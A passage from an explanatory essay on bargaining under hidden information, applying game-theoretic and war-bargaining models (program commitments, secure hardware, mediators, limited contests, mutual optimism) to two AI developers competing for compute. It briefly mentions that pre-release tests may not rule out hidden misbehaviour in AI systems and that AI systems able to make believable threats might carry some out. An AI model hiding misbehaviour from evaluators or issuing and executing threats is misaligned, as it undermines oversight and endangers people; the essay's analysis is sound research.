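The theorem assumes that nobody can fake what they disclose and that each party can make a binding commitment that depends on the commitments of others. The parties must also start from the same probabilities and have access to a random signal they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and power to commit, and present the result as an ideal to work towards.

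The theorem also doesn't show that the parties will choose a good equilibrium when one exists. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, says that if agents don't disclose conditionally, it must be because they can't. But they might also disagree about which division to commit to, and the theorem doesn't determine which one they will choose.

### How programs could carry it out

Computer programs can make commitments that depend on each other because they can read each other's code. In the simplest version, a program cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Two identical programs will then cooperate, but a single difference in their code prevents cooperation.

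DiGiovanni and Clifton instead build on an idea from Oesterheld (2019), in which each program simulates the other and responds to what the other would do. Their program discloses its information and carries out the deal if the other program would do the same, and punishes the other program if not.

Two such programs could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program has a small probability ε, at every level of simulation, of going ahead without checking the other. A shared random signal makes them do this together, so copies of the program always end up cooperating.

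A cheat can exploit the occasions when a program doesn't check, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. This is about 2% of that payoff at ε = 0.01 and about 23% at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε can make the simulation run longer, because it is only sure to stop once the random signal has fallen below ε at two levels in a row. That takes roughly 10,000 levels on average at ε = 0.01 and about 110 at ε = 0.1. The number of simulated calls can also grow exponentially with the number of levels.

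B would still have to prove that the code it has shown is the code it will run. If A can read all of B's code, A may also find B's secrets before committing to anything, so B would need to keep its strategy separate from its private data. And if two developers train their systems independently, the systems may be unable to interpret each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that sharing source code may be impractical and different implementations may be incompatible.

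### Secure hardware and attested tests

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect each other and can send out only the actions and disclosures that their commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside.

Stephenson and colleagues work out a version of this for inventors, who must describe an invention to sell it, though the buyer may then use it without paying. Their solution uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner.

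1. The seller's AI agent and the buyer's AI agent enter the protected environment, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 1 with the buyer's investment and 0.4 if the seller develops it alone. The agents divide the gain of 0.6 equally, so the price is 0.7. Without the hardware, the seller would have kept the invention secret and made 0.4.

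The agents don't have to be perfect. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer's agent makes random errors in what it pays, and the buyer still benefits on average until the errors reach 0.4. A budget cap raises that threshold to 0.6.

The security of the hardware matters more. The companies that provide it could steal the secret, so the model compares what they would gain with the penalty they would face if caught. If the chance of detection is 50%, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to the penalty. If three providers each hold part of the key and would all have to collude to steal it, the secret can be worth up to 21 times the penalty. But if the chance of detecting each provider is 10%, three providers can protect a secret worth only about 1.1 times the penalty. A state that controls the providers may not worry about a penalty.

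Two developers in a dispute would need less from the hardware than a buyer and a seller do. The hardware could release only A's chance of winning, or the division based on it, and delete its information about B's network.

The same hardware could also produce an *attested* evaluation. A would supply secret test questions and B its model. The processor would run the test and release a score, along with a signed statement identifying the program and model that produced it. Neither would see what the other supplied. But attestation doesn't show that the test predicts who would win the race. B could also try many tests on its own machines and request attestation only for those it expected to pass.

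B could also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method, to prove that its model reached a certain score without revealing anything else about it. Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks. Even proof of a single fact can help a rival, as news of the chain reaction would have, and the side receiving the proof may not know what to ask for. They imagine a buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, assumes it is a forklift, and discovers after paying that it is an elephant. A might likewise receive proof that B's model passes a coding test and not think to ask how much each attempt costs.

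Companies already sell processors with protected environments, such as Intel's SGX, although attackers can sometimes get secrets out of them. A more powerful cryptographic method, which would scramble a program to hide everything inside it, is still mostly theoretical. Stephenson and colleagues' scheme is a mathematical model showing that the incentives work if the hardware works as intended.

### A mediator who reveals only part of what it learns

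A mediator can help even when neither side can prove its strength. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study disputes in which each side knows its own strength but not the other's. Each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then either gives up or proposes a division, which either side can reject.

Suppose both developers now have unpublished models, and each developer is equally likely to be strong or weak. A race would destroy a fifth of the block. Equally strong developers have even chances of winning, so each expects 0.4 of the block from racing. A strong developer beats a weak one 80% of the time, so it expects 0.64. A strong developer that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 0.52 from racing and would refuse an equal split. In this case, the model gives the following best strategy for the mediator.

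| What the developers report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.64 for the strong one 69% of the time, and an equal split 31% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split 43% of the time, and gives up 57% of the time |

When a strong developer receives a proposal for an equal split, it can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. It puts the chance that the rival is weak at 42%, which makes racing worth exactly 0.5, so it accepts. If it knew the rival was weak, it would race.

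The mediator's secrecy also makes it safer for a weak developer to be honest, because admitting weakness doesn't always lead to a smaller share. Fewer talks then have to fail to discourage bluffing. The chance of a race is 14% with the mediator and 21% if the developers report directly to each other, because a strong developer then always gets 0.64 from a weak one, which makes bluffing more tempting.

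Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator with the power to enforce decisions could do no better than this mediator. In the example, though, the mediator does better than direct talks only if each developer's chance of being strong is between about 41% and 58%. Below that range direct talks do just as well, and above it an equal split is always acceptable. The comparison covers only simple talks of one or two rounds.

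The mediator must keep secrets and be willing to give up. When both developers report being strong, they would both rather split the block equally than race, but the mediator must still end the talks without a deal 57% of the time. If the developers expect it to keep trying, a weak developer risks less by bluffing, and the mediator may do no better than direct talks. The developers might be more convinced that the mediator will give up if it is a program whose code both have inspected than if it is a diplomat who wants an agreement.

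### Why capable AI systems might still not disclose

AI systems could become much better than people at proving things about themselves, because they can be copied and inspected in ways that a government can't. Clifton gives three reasons they might still fail to prove them.

Early AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine each other's inner workings or build more transparent successors. METR doubts that an ordinary pre-release test lets outsiders rule out hidden misbehaviour in today's systems, which gives this argument some support. But developers can help their systems by hiring evaluators, providing secure hardware or using a mediator, an option that requires no proof. The argument is more convincing when systems act without their developers' help or when developers refuse to give outsiders access.

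Transparency may also take time that a party in a race can't spare. The calculation is the same as for a capability that A could counter. If making its model inspectable delays a strong B and lowers its chance of winning by more than 0.1, B does better by racing at once. The objection is therefore strongest when the parties lose little by racing and small leads grow quickly. It is weaker if developers build in transparency from the beginning, or if both parties stop work during the inspection so that neither falls behind.

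Finally, some facts may be too complex to verify. Clifton gives the example of two advanced civilisations in the far future that could learn how willing the other is to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of each other. But parties don't need to know everything about each other to settle. With combined racing costs of 0.2, one division can suit both sides at every level of strength within a range 0.2 wide, so B only has to prove that A's chance of winning lies in such a range. This gets harder as the costs of the contest fall, because the range narrows.

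Clifton also warns that partial improvements in transparency and commitment can make things worse, even if perfecting both would prevent these conflicts. If AI systems become better at making believable threats, for example, they may make more of them and have to carry some out.

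## Contests as evidence, and how they bring demands together

If B can't or won't prove its strength, A can learn about it by competing with B on something small. Suppose the owner of the compute first offers a series of minor jobs, and the two developers compete for each one. Each competition is a *limited contest*, unlike the full race. The job is worth almost nothing and doesn't decide who gets the compute, so the developers can keep bargaining. Sanchez-Pages's *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information* gives other examples, such as skirmishes between armies and the discovery of evidence before a trial. It also cites an estimate that about 65% of wars between states end in a negotiated settlement rather than a fight to the finish.

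### Why a result is better evidence than a claim

A weak B can make the same claims as a strong B and refuse the same offers, but it can't win as often. *Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay, 2008) makes this point about armies. Leaders can make outrageous demands in negotiations or leak false intelligence, but an army can't fight as if it were better led or better equipped than it is.

Each side also loses something by fighting. If a weak side would have given up by now, continuing to fight is evidence that a side is strong, whoever won the last round.

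Sanchez-Pages quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote in 1904 that exact knowledge of relative strength would do more than anything else to prevent a fight, but that the two sides can often get that knowledge only by fighting.

### Two losses and a lower demand

Suppose A wins each small job with probability 0.4 if B is strong and 0.7 if B is weak, the same probabilities as in the full race. By Bayes' rule, each loss for A multiplies the odds that B is strong by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each win divides them by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. A initially thinks B is 30% likely to be strong (q = 0.3).

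| Results so far | Odds that B is strong | Probability that B is strong | A's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 30% | 0.8 |
| One loss | 0.86 | 46% | 0.8 |
| Two losses | 1.71 | 63% | 0.5 |
| Two losses, then a win | 0.98 | 49% | 0.8 |

One loss makes A less confident but doesn't change its demand. A second loss takes A past the 0.6 threshold, so it lowers its demand to 0.5, which even a strong B accepts. If A wins the next job before making an offer, it goes back to demanding 0.8.

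Suppose the developers run a fixed number of these contests and A makes its single offer at the end. With two contests, A makes the safe offer only after losing both. A strong B wins both 36% of the time, so the chance of a full race is 0.3 × 0.64, or about 19%.

| Number of small contests | Chance of a full race | A's average gain from holding them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – |
| 2 | 19% | 0.003 |
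| 10 | 11% | 0.028 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.042 |

The contests prevent many races, but A gains very little from them. Even with ten contests, A gains less than 0.003 of the block per contest, so A would do better to make the risky demand at once if each contest took more than that from it. With two contests, a weak B gets about seven-eighths of what is saved, because it sometimes wins both by luck and gets 0.5 of the compute instead of 0.2.

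These figures are based on the assumption that the parties compete, count the results and then bargain once, without acting strategically between rounds. In reality, A could make an offer after each contest, and B's reply would also be evidence.

### Learning from battles and from offers

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, analyses a war in which the sides learn in both ways. Two states take turns making offers on how to divide a stream of benefits. Whenever one refuses an offer, they fight a battle over one of a fixed number of military objectives. Both suffer losses in the battle, and the winner moves one objective closer to total victory. A state that runs out of objectives loses everything.

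If both states know each side's chance of winning a battle, the first offer succeeds and they never fight, so luck in battle does not cause war in this model. Slantchev then assumes that only side 2 knows the chances. Side 1 thinks side 2 may be weak, moderately strong or strong. If both sides are patient enough, the war goes as follows.

1. Side 1 makes an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. If side 2 refuses, they fight a battle.
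2. A moderately strong side 2 makes an offer that side 1 accepts. A strong side 2 makes a demand that side 1 is certain to refuse, and they fight again.
3. Side 1 now knows that its opponent is strong. It offers terms that a strong opponent accepts.

The war therefore ends after at most two battles. The demands converge because each refusal rules out a weaker kind of opponent, and side 1 has less reason to hold out against those that remain.

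Side 1 can learn more about its opponent from a refused offer than from a battle. Suppose side 2 is equally likely to be weak, moderately strong or strong, and that side 1 wins a battle with probability 0.7 against a weak opponent, 0.55 against a moderately strong one and 0.4 against a strong one. If side 1 loses a battle, the chance that side 2 is weak falls from 33% to 22%. Further losses reduce it, but never to zero. If side 2 refuses the first offer, the chance falls to zero immediately, because a weak opponent would have accepted.

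The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. After the refusal, side 1 thinks its opponent is equally likely to be strong or moderately strong. Winning the battle then lowers the chance of a strong opponent to 42%, while losing raises it to 57%. Side 1 asks for more after a win, both because a strong opponent is now less likely and because its own military position has improved. Slantchev suggests that this is why armies often try to gain ground just before an armistice.

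### Why a weak side does not always refuse

A weak side could refuse the first offer to look strong. The example of the two developers shows what can stop this. Suppose that when B refuses an offer, the two hold one limited contest that leaves each of them 0.02 worse off. This time, winning the contest also raises the winner's chance of winning the full race by 0.1. Suppose also that A treats a refusal as proof that B is strong. A then offers B what a strong B would expect from racing, which is 0.6 of the compute if B won the limited contest and 0.4 if it lost.

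- A strong B wins the limited contest 60% of the time. By refusing, it expects 0.52 − 0.02 = 0.50.
- A weak B wins it 30% of the time. By refusing, it expects 0.46 − 0.02 = 0.44.

If A's first offer gives B 0.44, only a strong B gains by refusing, so A was right to treat a refusal as proof that B is strong. At q = 0.3, A averages 0.53 with this plan, compared with 0.50 if it opens with an offer that a strong B would accept and 0.51 if it races.

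The full race never happens, but a weak B now gets 0.44 instead of the 0.2 it would have got from a single risky offer. B can hold out for more because it knows A will make a better offer after a refusal. Slantchev finds the same pattern in his model, where uncertainty helps weak states and hurts strong ones. A weak state can even gain by starting a short war that it would lose if the fighting continued.

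The plan works only because the limited contest changes the odds of the full race. If it didn't, both kinds of B would expect 0.48 from refusing. A weak B would then refuse whenever a strong one did, and A would learn nothing from the refusal.

Patience makes fighting more likely in this model. A patient side cares more about the terms it will live with afterwards, so it is more willing to fight for better ones. The war tends to last longer when the possible levels of strength are further apart. When they are close together, side 1 gains little from learning which kind of opponent it faces, and the two sides settle immediately or after a short delay.

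### What has to converge

Slantchev's *principle of convergence* is that fighting stops being useful once the sides have nothing more to learn from it. They can then settle, because both know roughly what each would get by continuing.

The two sides can settle once they agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree about who will win. Slantchev contrasts this with older accounts, in which a war ends when both sides can see who is going to win. He concludes that a state can rationally stop fighting without expecting defeat, or start fighting without expecting victory.

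Sanchez-Pages objects that converging beliefs don't guarantee a settlement. In Slantchev's model, battles happen only because one side has refused an offer. If a side can choose a limited contest at any time, it may start one to get better terms, even when an agreement is already available.

### How other models differ

Filson and Werner (2002) and Powell (2004) also studied bargaining during war. In both models, only the uninformed side makes offers, so the other side can't prove its strength by making an extreme demand.

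| Model | What one side hides | Who makes offers | What the other side learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filson and Werner | Strength | The uninformed side | Refusals and battle results |
| Powell | Strength or costs | The uninformed side | Refusals and the fact that the opponent has not collapsed |
| Slantchev | Strength | Both sides in turn | Refusals, counteroffers and battle results |

In Filson and Werner's model, the uninformed side makes a low offer, fights a battle if the other side refuses, and then makes a better offer. It demands more after a victory and less after a defeat. In Powell's model, a battle has no winner unless one side collapses. The uninformed side can only become more pessimistic as the war goes on, since each battle the opponent survives is further evidence of its strength.

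Powell's comparison of hidden costs with hidden strength matters when the sides can exchange many offers between battles. In the earlier example of hidden costs, A's chance of winning was 0.4 whatever B's costs were, so racing was worth 0.3 to A in either case. If B refused a demand of 0.8, A would conclude that B's costs were low and would quickly lower its demand to 0.5 to avoid a race. A high-cost B would predict this and refuse the first demand too, so A would gain nothing by starting high. Economists call the general version of this result the *Coase conjecture*. In its original form, a seller can't keep a price high because customers know that a lower one is coming.

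Hidden strength is different because whenever A thinks B is less than one-third likely to be strong, A would rather race than settle on terms that a strong B would accept. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2023) explain Powell's finding that if the opponent is likely enough to be weak, the two sides may fight at least one battle however intensely they bargain beforehand.

### When beliefs converge slowly

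Even when both sides compete honestly, evidence can take a long time to accumulate. In the small contests above, a strong B needs at least six or seven rounds on average to move A from q = 0.3 to the threshold. If the jobs depended more on luck, so that A won half of them against a strong B and 60% against a weak one, a loss would multiply the odds that B is strong by only 1.25, and a win would divide them by 1.2. The average would then rise to at least 60 rounds. Long before that, the contests could have used more resources than the race would.

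The sides can also slow learning by refusing to negotiate. In Slantchev's model, a state that rejects an offer must make a counteroffer, and he acknowledges that this speeds up learning. Real governments often avoid negotiating until after an armistice, partly, he suggests, because offers reveal so much.

A weak side's incentive to hold out can delay a settlement too. Baliga and Sjöström show that hidden strength alone can sometimes explain a long war, even if the sides can make lasting agreements. Fearon had argued in 2013 that it couldn't, because the uninformed side would improve its offer so quickly that the war would end almost at once. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, A keeps making offers while the two sides fight. Either side can collapse at any moment, and a weak B collapses at a higher rate than a strong one.

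Settling early is difficult when the payoffs that A and a strong B expect from fighting on add up to more than the whole prize. Any early settlement would then leave one of them worse off than fighting on, and either can refuse. A won't offer what a strong B demands until it is fairly sure that B is strong. A weak B can pretend to be strong and wait for the same offer, so A learns very little from refusals and has to rely mainly on the fact that B has not yet been defeated.

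Fighting can last for months. Suppose A collapses at a rate of 0.4 a year, a strong B at 0.27 and a weak B at 0.93. As in the worked example, A then has a 0.4 chance of outlasting a strong B and a 0.7 chance of outlasting a weak one. Each side gets 40% of the benefits while they fight, so a fifth is wasted, and both discount the future at 10% a year. If A starts at q = 0.3, Baliga and Sjöström's theorem implies that a strong B has at least a 58% chance of fighting for six months or more, and at least a 31% chance of fighting for a year or more. These minimums stay the same however quickly A can make new offers.

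Baliga and Sjöström also describe one bleaker equilibrium in full. In it, A offers nothing until it thinks B is about 91% likely to be strong, which takes 4.7 years with these numbers. One side has usually collapsed by then, and only about 4% of fights against a strong B last long enough to end in a deal. They expect other equilibria in which A improves its offers gradually, but their minimums apply to those as well.

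Outside help can lengthen the delay. If an ally makes a strong B less likely to collapse, a strong B will demand more and a weak B has more to gain by imitating it, so the minimum length of the fight goes up.

Contests reveal even less about how much a side wants to take. Suppose A knows B's strength but not its aims. One kind of B would be satisfied with half the compute, and another would accept half now and come back for the rest. Both win small contests equally often, so the results don't help A tell them apart, and neither do B's replies if both kinds accept the same offers. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger finds a similar difference in two centuries of wars between states. When leaders expect an easy victory, they usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. The most destructive wars come from mistrust of the other side's intentions, which battles do little to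 correct.

### What the records of past wars show

Ramsay tested two versions of the idea that battles end wars by providing information. If battles teach leaders how likely they are to win, a war should become increasingly likely to end as that information accumulates. If battles instead weed out states that were bluffing, the chance of an ending should rise at first and then fall, because the states still fighting by then were not bluffing.

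Ramsay used a US Army dataset on battles and kept only those from the twentieth century, which have better historical records. Because the two versions predict curves of different shapes, he used a semiparametric method, which lets the data determine much of the curve's shape. According to Sanchez-Pages, Ramsay found that information from battles made a war more likely to end during its first 40 days and had no effect after that.

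Sanchez-Pages thinks this is evidence against the idea that fighting informs the two sides, but it's hard to be sure. As he points out, each new skirmish should change beliefs less than the one before, so learning would also have most of its effect early. An early effect that fades also looks somewhat like the weeding out of bluffers.

The data also cover mostly wars that involved Western powers or Israel, and they leave out naval battles, including major ones such as Tsushima in the Russo-Japanese War. Coverage is uneven, with more than 20 entries for Okinawa alone and one for the Soviet-Finnish war. Min (2021) has since assembled a broader dataset, with the dates and outcomes of 1,708 battles in 97 wars between states since 1823.

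*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger, 2016) uses the timing of each country's battle deaths in all the interstate wars in the standard Correlates of War catalogue. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting didn't make settlement more likely. This fits the idea that leaders learn from a long record rather than a single shock, although Ramsay mentions historians who think surprising battles matter most.

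Some of this learning happens when a country replaces its leader, so its demands can fall even if nobody in it has changed their mind. New leaders with no political ties to the person who started the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. This pattern was strongest in autocracies.

Sanchez-Pages reviews several other studies.

- In 2004 Slantchev found that the ratio of casualties soon outweighed the countries' visible pre-war capabilities in explaining how long a war lasted. The countries that started wars also got worse terms the longer they fought. Both results are what his theory predicts if the side that starts the war is usually the one that misjudged its opponent.
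- In colonial and imperial wars that ended in a settlement, Sanchez-Pages himself found that an ending became more likely as time passed. In those that ended with the destruction of one side, the chance stayed flat. Studies that put both kinds of war together could therefore miss the effect.
- Schnell and Gramm found that unions with recent experience of a strike were less likely to strike again.

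None of these studies can separate learning from the other effects of fighting. An army that loses 50,000 soldiers has learned something about its strength, but it is also weaker, and its government may be less willing to go on. All three changes would make a settlement more likely. A union that avoids a second strike may have learned how strong the employer is, or it may have run out of money. Nobody recorded what the leaders believed before and after each battle, and the data on wars leave out disputes that the parties settled before fighting.

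Case studies give more direct evidence of leaders' beliefs. Sanchez-Pages cites work by Goemans showing that Germany planned its 1916 attack at Verdun to change France's estimate of its own strength. This is good evidence that a government saw a battle as a way to send information, but it doesn't show that France drew the conclusion Germany wanted.

### Whether a trial could replace the contest

If a contest is useful mainly because of what it reveals, a less damaging one might work as well. Sanchez-Pages argues that other events can replace a limited conflict if their results are public and related to the likely result of the final contest. The substitute doesn't have to be damaging or involve the other side. When one colony defeats a colonial power, other colonies learn about that power's strength. Neighbours can also learn something about how a war would go from a missile test over the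 sea.

A trial that meets both conditions can still do harm, as the laboratory's test did, if A would otherwise have made a safe offer. Suppose A holds one small contest before it makes its offer, and makes the risky demand only if it wins. The chance of a full race then falls from 50% to 20% at q = 0.5, but rises from zero to 28% at q = 0.7, where A would have made the safe offer without the contest.

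Sanchez-Pages proves a general version of this. In his model, the uninformed side can choose a battle instead of making an offer. The battle can prevent an all-out conflict if that side would otherwise have made an offer that risked rejection. But if it would have made an offer that everyone would have accepted, the battle delays settlement and may lead to an unnecessary conflict.

To persuade both sides, a trial has to depend on the same strengths as the real contest, in about the same proportions. If the race will last a year and reward money, staff and the ability to build on an early lead, a one-week coding competition measures only part of what decides it. A trial would also be informative if doing well in it predicted doing badly in the race, as long as both sides knew this. Sanchez-Pages mentions the claim that armies good at guerrilla warfare tend to do badly in open battle. A trial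 is much less useful if its relationship to the race is unknown, because A can't calculate how far to move its estimate.

For the trial to be good evidence, each side also has to compete as it would in the race. B has a strong reason to win, since a win can raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5. A weak B might put all its best engineers on a one-week trial, which it couldn't do for a year. If A expects this, it learns little from a win for B. The developers could limit each side's staff and compute, or make the trial long enough that neither side can sustain an unusual effort. Both options make the trial more expensive.

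When a trial has nothing at stake, a refusal to settle beforehand also stops being informative. Suppose q = 0.5 and A offers to settle before a free trial, leaving B with 0.2. A weak B would refuse, because it has a 30% chance of winning the trial and getting 0.5, and otherwise still gets 0.2, for an expected 0.29. A strong B would refuse too, so A learns nothing until the trial is over. In Slantchev's war, a weak state has a reason to accept early because the next battle will probably leave it in a worse position. A free trial can provide the evidence a battle would, but it doesn't give a weak B that reason to settle early. Because free trials are easy to repeat, A can recover some of the lost information by holding more of them. In the earlier table, 20 contests reduced the chance of a race from 30% to 4%.

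A simulation can't calculate who would win until someone enters each side's strength, and A doesn't know B's strength. If B supplies the figure, a weak B will enter the figure for a strong one. The simulation can still help two sides that agree on the inputs but disagree about what follows from them.

AI systems allow something between a simulation and a contest, because a developer can enter the system itself instead of a description of it. Two AI agents that represent the parties to a lawsuit could argue the case before a mock court, using the same evidence and rules as the real court. As in a real trial, the result would depend on the facts of the case and on how well the agents argue. The result would be good evidence about the lawsuit if the mock judges decide as real judges do and each party has to use the same agent in court. If a party could switch to a better agent or a human lawyer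 afterwards, the other side would have much less reason to lower its demand after losing.

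## Disagreement that remains after both sides have seen the evidence

Tests, disclosures and small contests lead to a deal only if both sides draw similar conclusions from them. Suppose A and B have seen the same results and neither is hiding anything, but A puts its chance of winning the race at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4. Each knows the other's estimate and thinks it is wrong.

### When two estimates leave no deal

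Each side works out its no-deal value from its own estimate. A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from racing, so it wants at least 0.6 of the compute. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will concede at most 0.5, and no split of the compute satisfies both.

More generally, let pA be A's estimate of its own chance and pB be B's estimate of A's chance. A wants at least pA − cA, and B will concede at most pB + cB. No deal exists when the first amount is larger than the second, which is the same as

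pA − pB > cA + cB

In the example, the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs total only 0.2.

*Mutual optimism* means that both sides rate their own chances of winning so highly that the estimates can't both be right. For example, if A gives itself a 0.7 chance and B gives itself 0.6, the estimates add up to 1.3, but the true chances can't add up to more than 1 because only one side can win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made mutual optimism one of the best-known explanations of war.

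Disagreement about relative strength can prevent a deal even when both sides think the same side will probably win. Suppose each side would give up 0.1 of its expected share to avoid a race. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B puts A's chance at 0.1, A wants at least 0.3 but B will concede at most 0.2, so they race. Two optimistic sides can still reach a deal if their estimates are close. If A puts its chance at 0.55 and B puts it at 0.45, both would accept any share for A from 0.45 to 0.55. When both sides are pessimistic about their own chances, disagreement can widen the range of acceptable deals. If A puts its chance at 0.4 and B puts it at 0.7, both would accept any share for A from 0.3 to 0.8.

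### Whether rational parties can disagree this much

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational opponents. They start with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree, and each pays a small fee if the bet goes ahead.

1. Alice might think she should bet if she has a 4, 5 or 6, since she would then be more likely to win than to lose.
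2. But Bob reasons the same way, so he will bet only if he has at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, the best she can do against him is tie, so she shouldn't bet.
3. Bob won't bet with a 4 either. If Alice has a 5, she can now only tie or lose, so she shouldn't bet with a 5.
4. That leaves only the 6s. Two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody ever bets.

The two developers can reason in the same way. Suppose each privately tests its own model, and each test is equally likely to go well or badly. The table shows A's chance of winning the race.

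| | B's test goes well | B's test goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| A's test goes well | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| A's test goes badly | 0.25 | 0.55 |

If both tests go well, A averages the top row and puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B averages the left column and puts A's chance at 0.4. Suppose they could instead agree to a split that gives A 0.55. Judging only by its own test, each would rather race. But a developer whose test had gone badly would accept the split, so A can infer from B's readiness to race that B's test went well. A's chance is then 0.55 and racing is worth only 0.45 to it, so A prefers the split. B can make the same inference about A.

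Fey and Ramsay's theorem makes four main assumptions.

- The two sides have a *common prior*, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed.
- Both sides know when a war is about to start.
- War happens only if both sides choose it, so either can have a settlement instead.
- The terms of that settlement may depend on the facts, but not on how either side behaves in the crisis.

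The proof starts with all the situations in which the two sides fight. Since either could have settled, each must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, on average across those situations. With a common prior, both averages use the same probabilities, so we can add them. Fighting would have to give the two sides at least as much in total as settling. But fighting always wastes something, so there can be no situations in which they fight.

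The theorem also holds when leaders are irrational in some ways, such as sometimes ignoring bad news or failing to notice that the absence of a warning is informative.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), keep the common prior but reject the assumption that either side can impose a settlement. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and each side has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If the fixed settlement gives one side only 0.2, that side would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's game it can't, because its opponent can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Neither side has private information in this example, so their beliefs don't explain the peace.

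Fey and Ramsay imagine two countries with a hotline and argue that one would always call with an acceptable offer before the fighting began. Slantchev and Tarar model a hotline that lets the side content with the status quo reopen talks whenever its opponent chooses war. In their model, that side never concedes anything, because its opponent can't fight without its consent.

The objection applies to the race for compute. B can start training whenever it likes, and A can't stop it by asking for more talks.

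The dice game also differs from a crisis in that a player with a low roll gains nothing by offering to bet, so an offer is reliable evidence of a high roll. In a crisis, a weak B gains by appearing ready to race if this makes A concede more, so B's apparent readiness is weaker evidence of strength.

In Slantchev and Tarar's account, mutual optimism causes war by leading one side to make a risky demand. A thinks B is probably weak and demands a 0.8 share, but B knows it is strong and refuses. They race only when both are optimistic in this sense. Fey and Ramsay don't count this as mutual optimism, because B's refusal shows A that B is strong, and A would then rather settle.

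Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true only with two levels of strength. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 against a weak B, 0.5 against a middling one and 0.25 against a strong one. A thinks B is 30% likely to be strong and 33% likely to be middling. Its best demand is 0.85, which only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, A raises its estimate that B is strong to 48%, which is low enough that A still prefers a risky demand of 0.6 to a safe one of 0.35. A can remain optimistic after one refusal, although a second would convince it that B is strong.

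Much of this dispute is about whether to measure optimism when A makes its demand or just before the race. Neither paper shows that rational parties with a common prior could openly hold estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, and Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that they can't. If two people start from the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on, their estimates must be equal. So A and B must have started from different probabilities, or at least one of them reasoned incorrectly.

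Fey and Ramsay show that any model in which rational parties start from different probabilities is mathematically equivalent to one in which they start from the same probabilities but process information badly. They also accept that different starting probabilities may make war by mutual optimism possible again.

### When optimists still agree at once

Economists used to think that optimism about future talks was enough to delay an agreement. Ali (2006) gives a simple example. Two people can divide a dollar today or, if they wait, 60 cents tomorrow. Tomorrow is the last chance to agree, so whoever makes the offer then will take all 60 cents, and each is certain they will be the one making it. Each therefore wants at least 60 cents today, so they can't agree on how to divide the dollar.

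Adding an earlier day reverses the result. They would still fail to agree on the middle day, so on the first day each expects to wait two days for a dollar that will by then be worth 36 cents. A dollar is easily enough to give each of them 36 cents now, so they settle on the first day.

Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), proves that two sides agree immediately if both will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough. If they delayed, their continued optimism would leave little room for a deal in the near future, so neither side expects to gain much by waiting.

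Yildiz's result doesn't help two developers, A and B, with estimates of 0.7 and 0.4, because they disagree about the result of a race that either can start today. Yildiz's bargainers disagree about who will get to make offers, and if they don't agree, they can only keep bargaining.

Two developers, A and B, may still be able to settle if the deal depends on something they disagree about. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning an inexpensive test, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. They agree that A will get 0.8 of the compute if it wins and 0.2 if it loses. Each expects more compute from this deal than from racing, with A expecting 0.62 instead of 0.6 and B expecting 0.56 instead of 0.5. In a model of bargaining over risky assets, Yildiz finds that immediate agreement is always one possible equilibrium if the parties can make every efficient deal at every stage. The developers would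 need a test that neither can manipulate and a way to make the loser honour the result.

### Waiting for evidence to persuade the other side

Two optimistic sides may delay a deal if they expect new evidence, because each thinks the evidence will prove it right and that the other will then accept its terms.

In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) works out how long two bargaining sides wait before settling. In each round, a randomly chosen side makes an offer, and a side that expects to make more offers expects a better deal. The two sides start with different estimates of how often each will make the offer, and both update those estimates as they see who gets chosen.

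Suppose player 1 thinks it has a 50% chance of making any given offer, while player 2 puts player 1's chance at 25%. Each holds its view about as firmly as if it had already watched four offers. After t rounds, the gap between the estimates is

1/(t + 4)

Each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by 1%. With these numbers, the players in Yildiz's model let five rounds pass and settle in the sixth. Both know from the beginning when they will settle, but neither will accept the other's terms any earlier, so the delay wastes about 5% of the prize.

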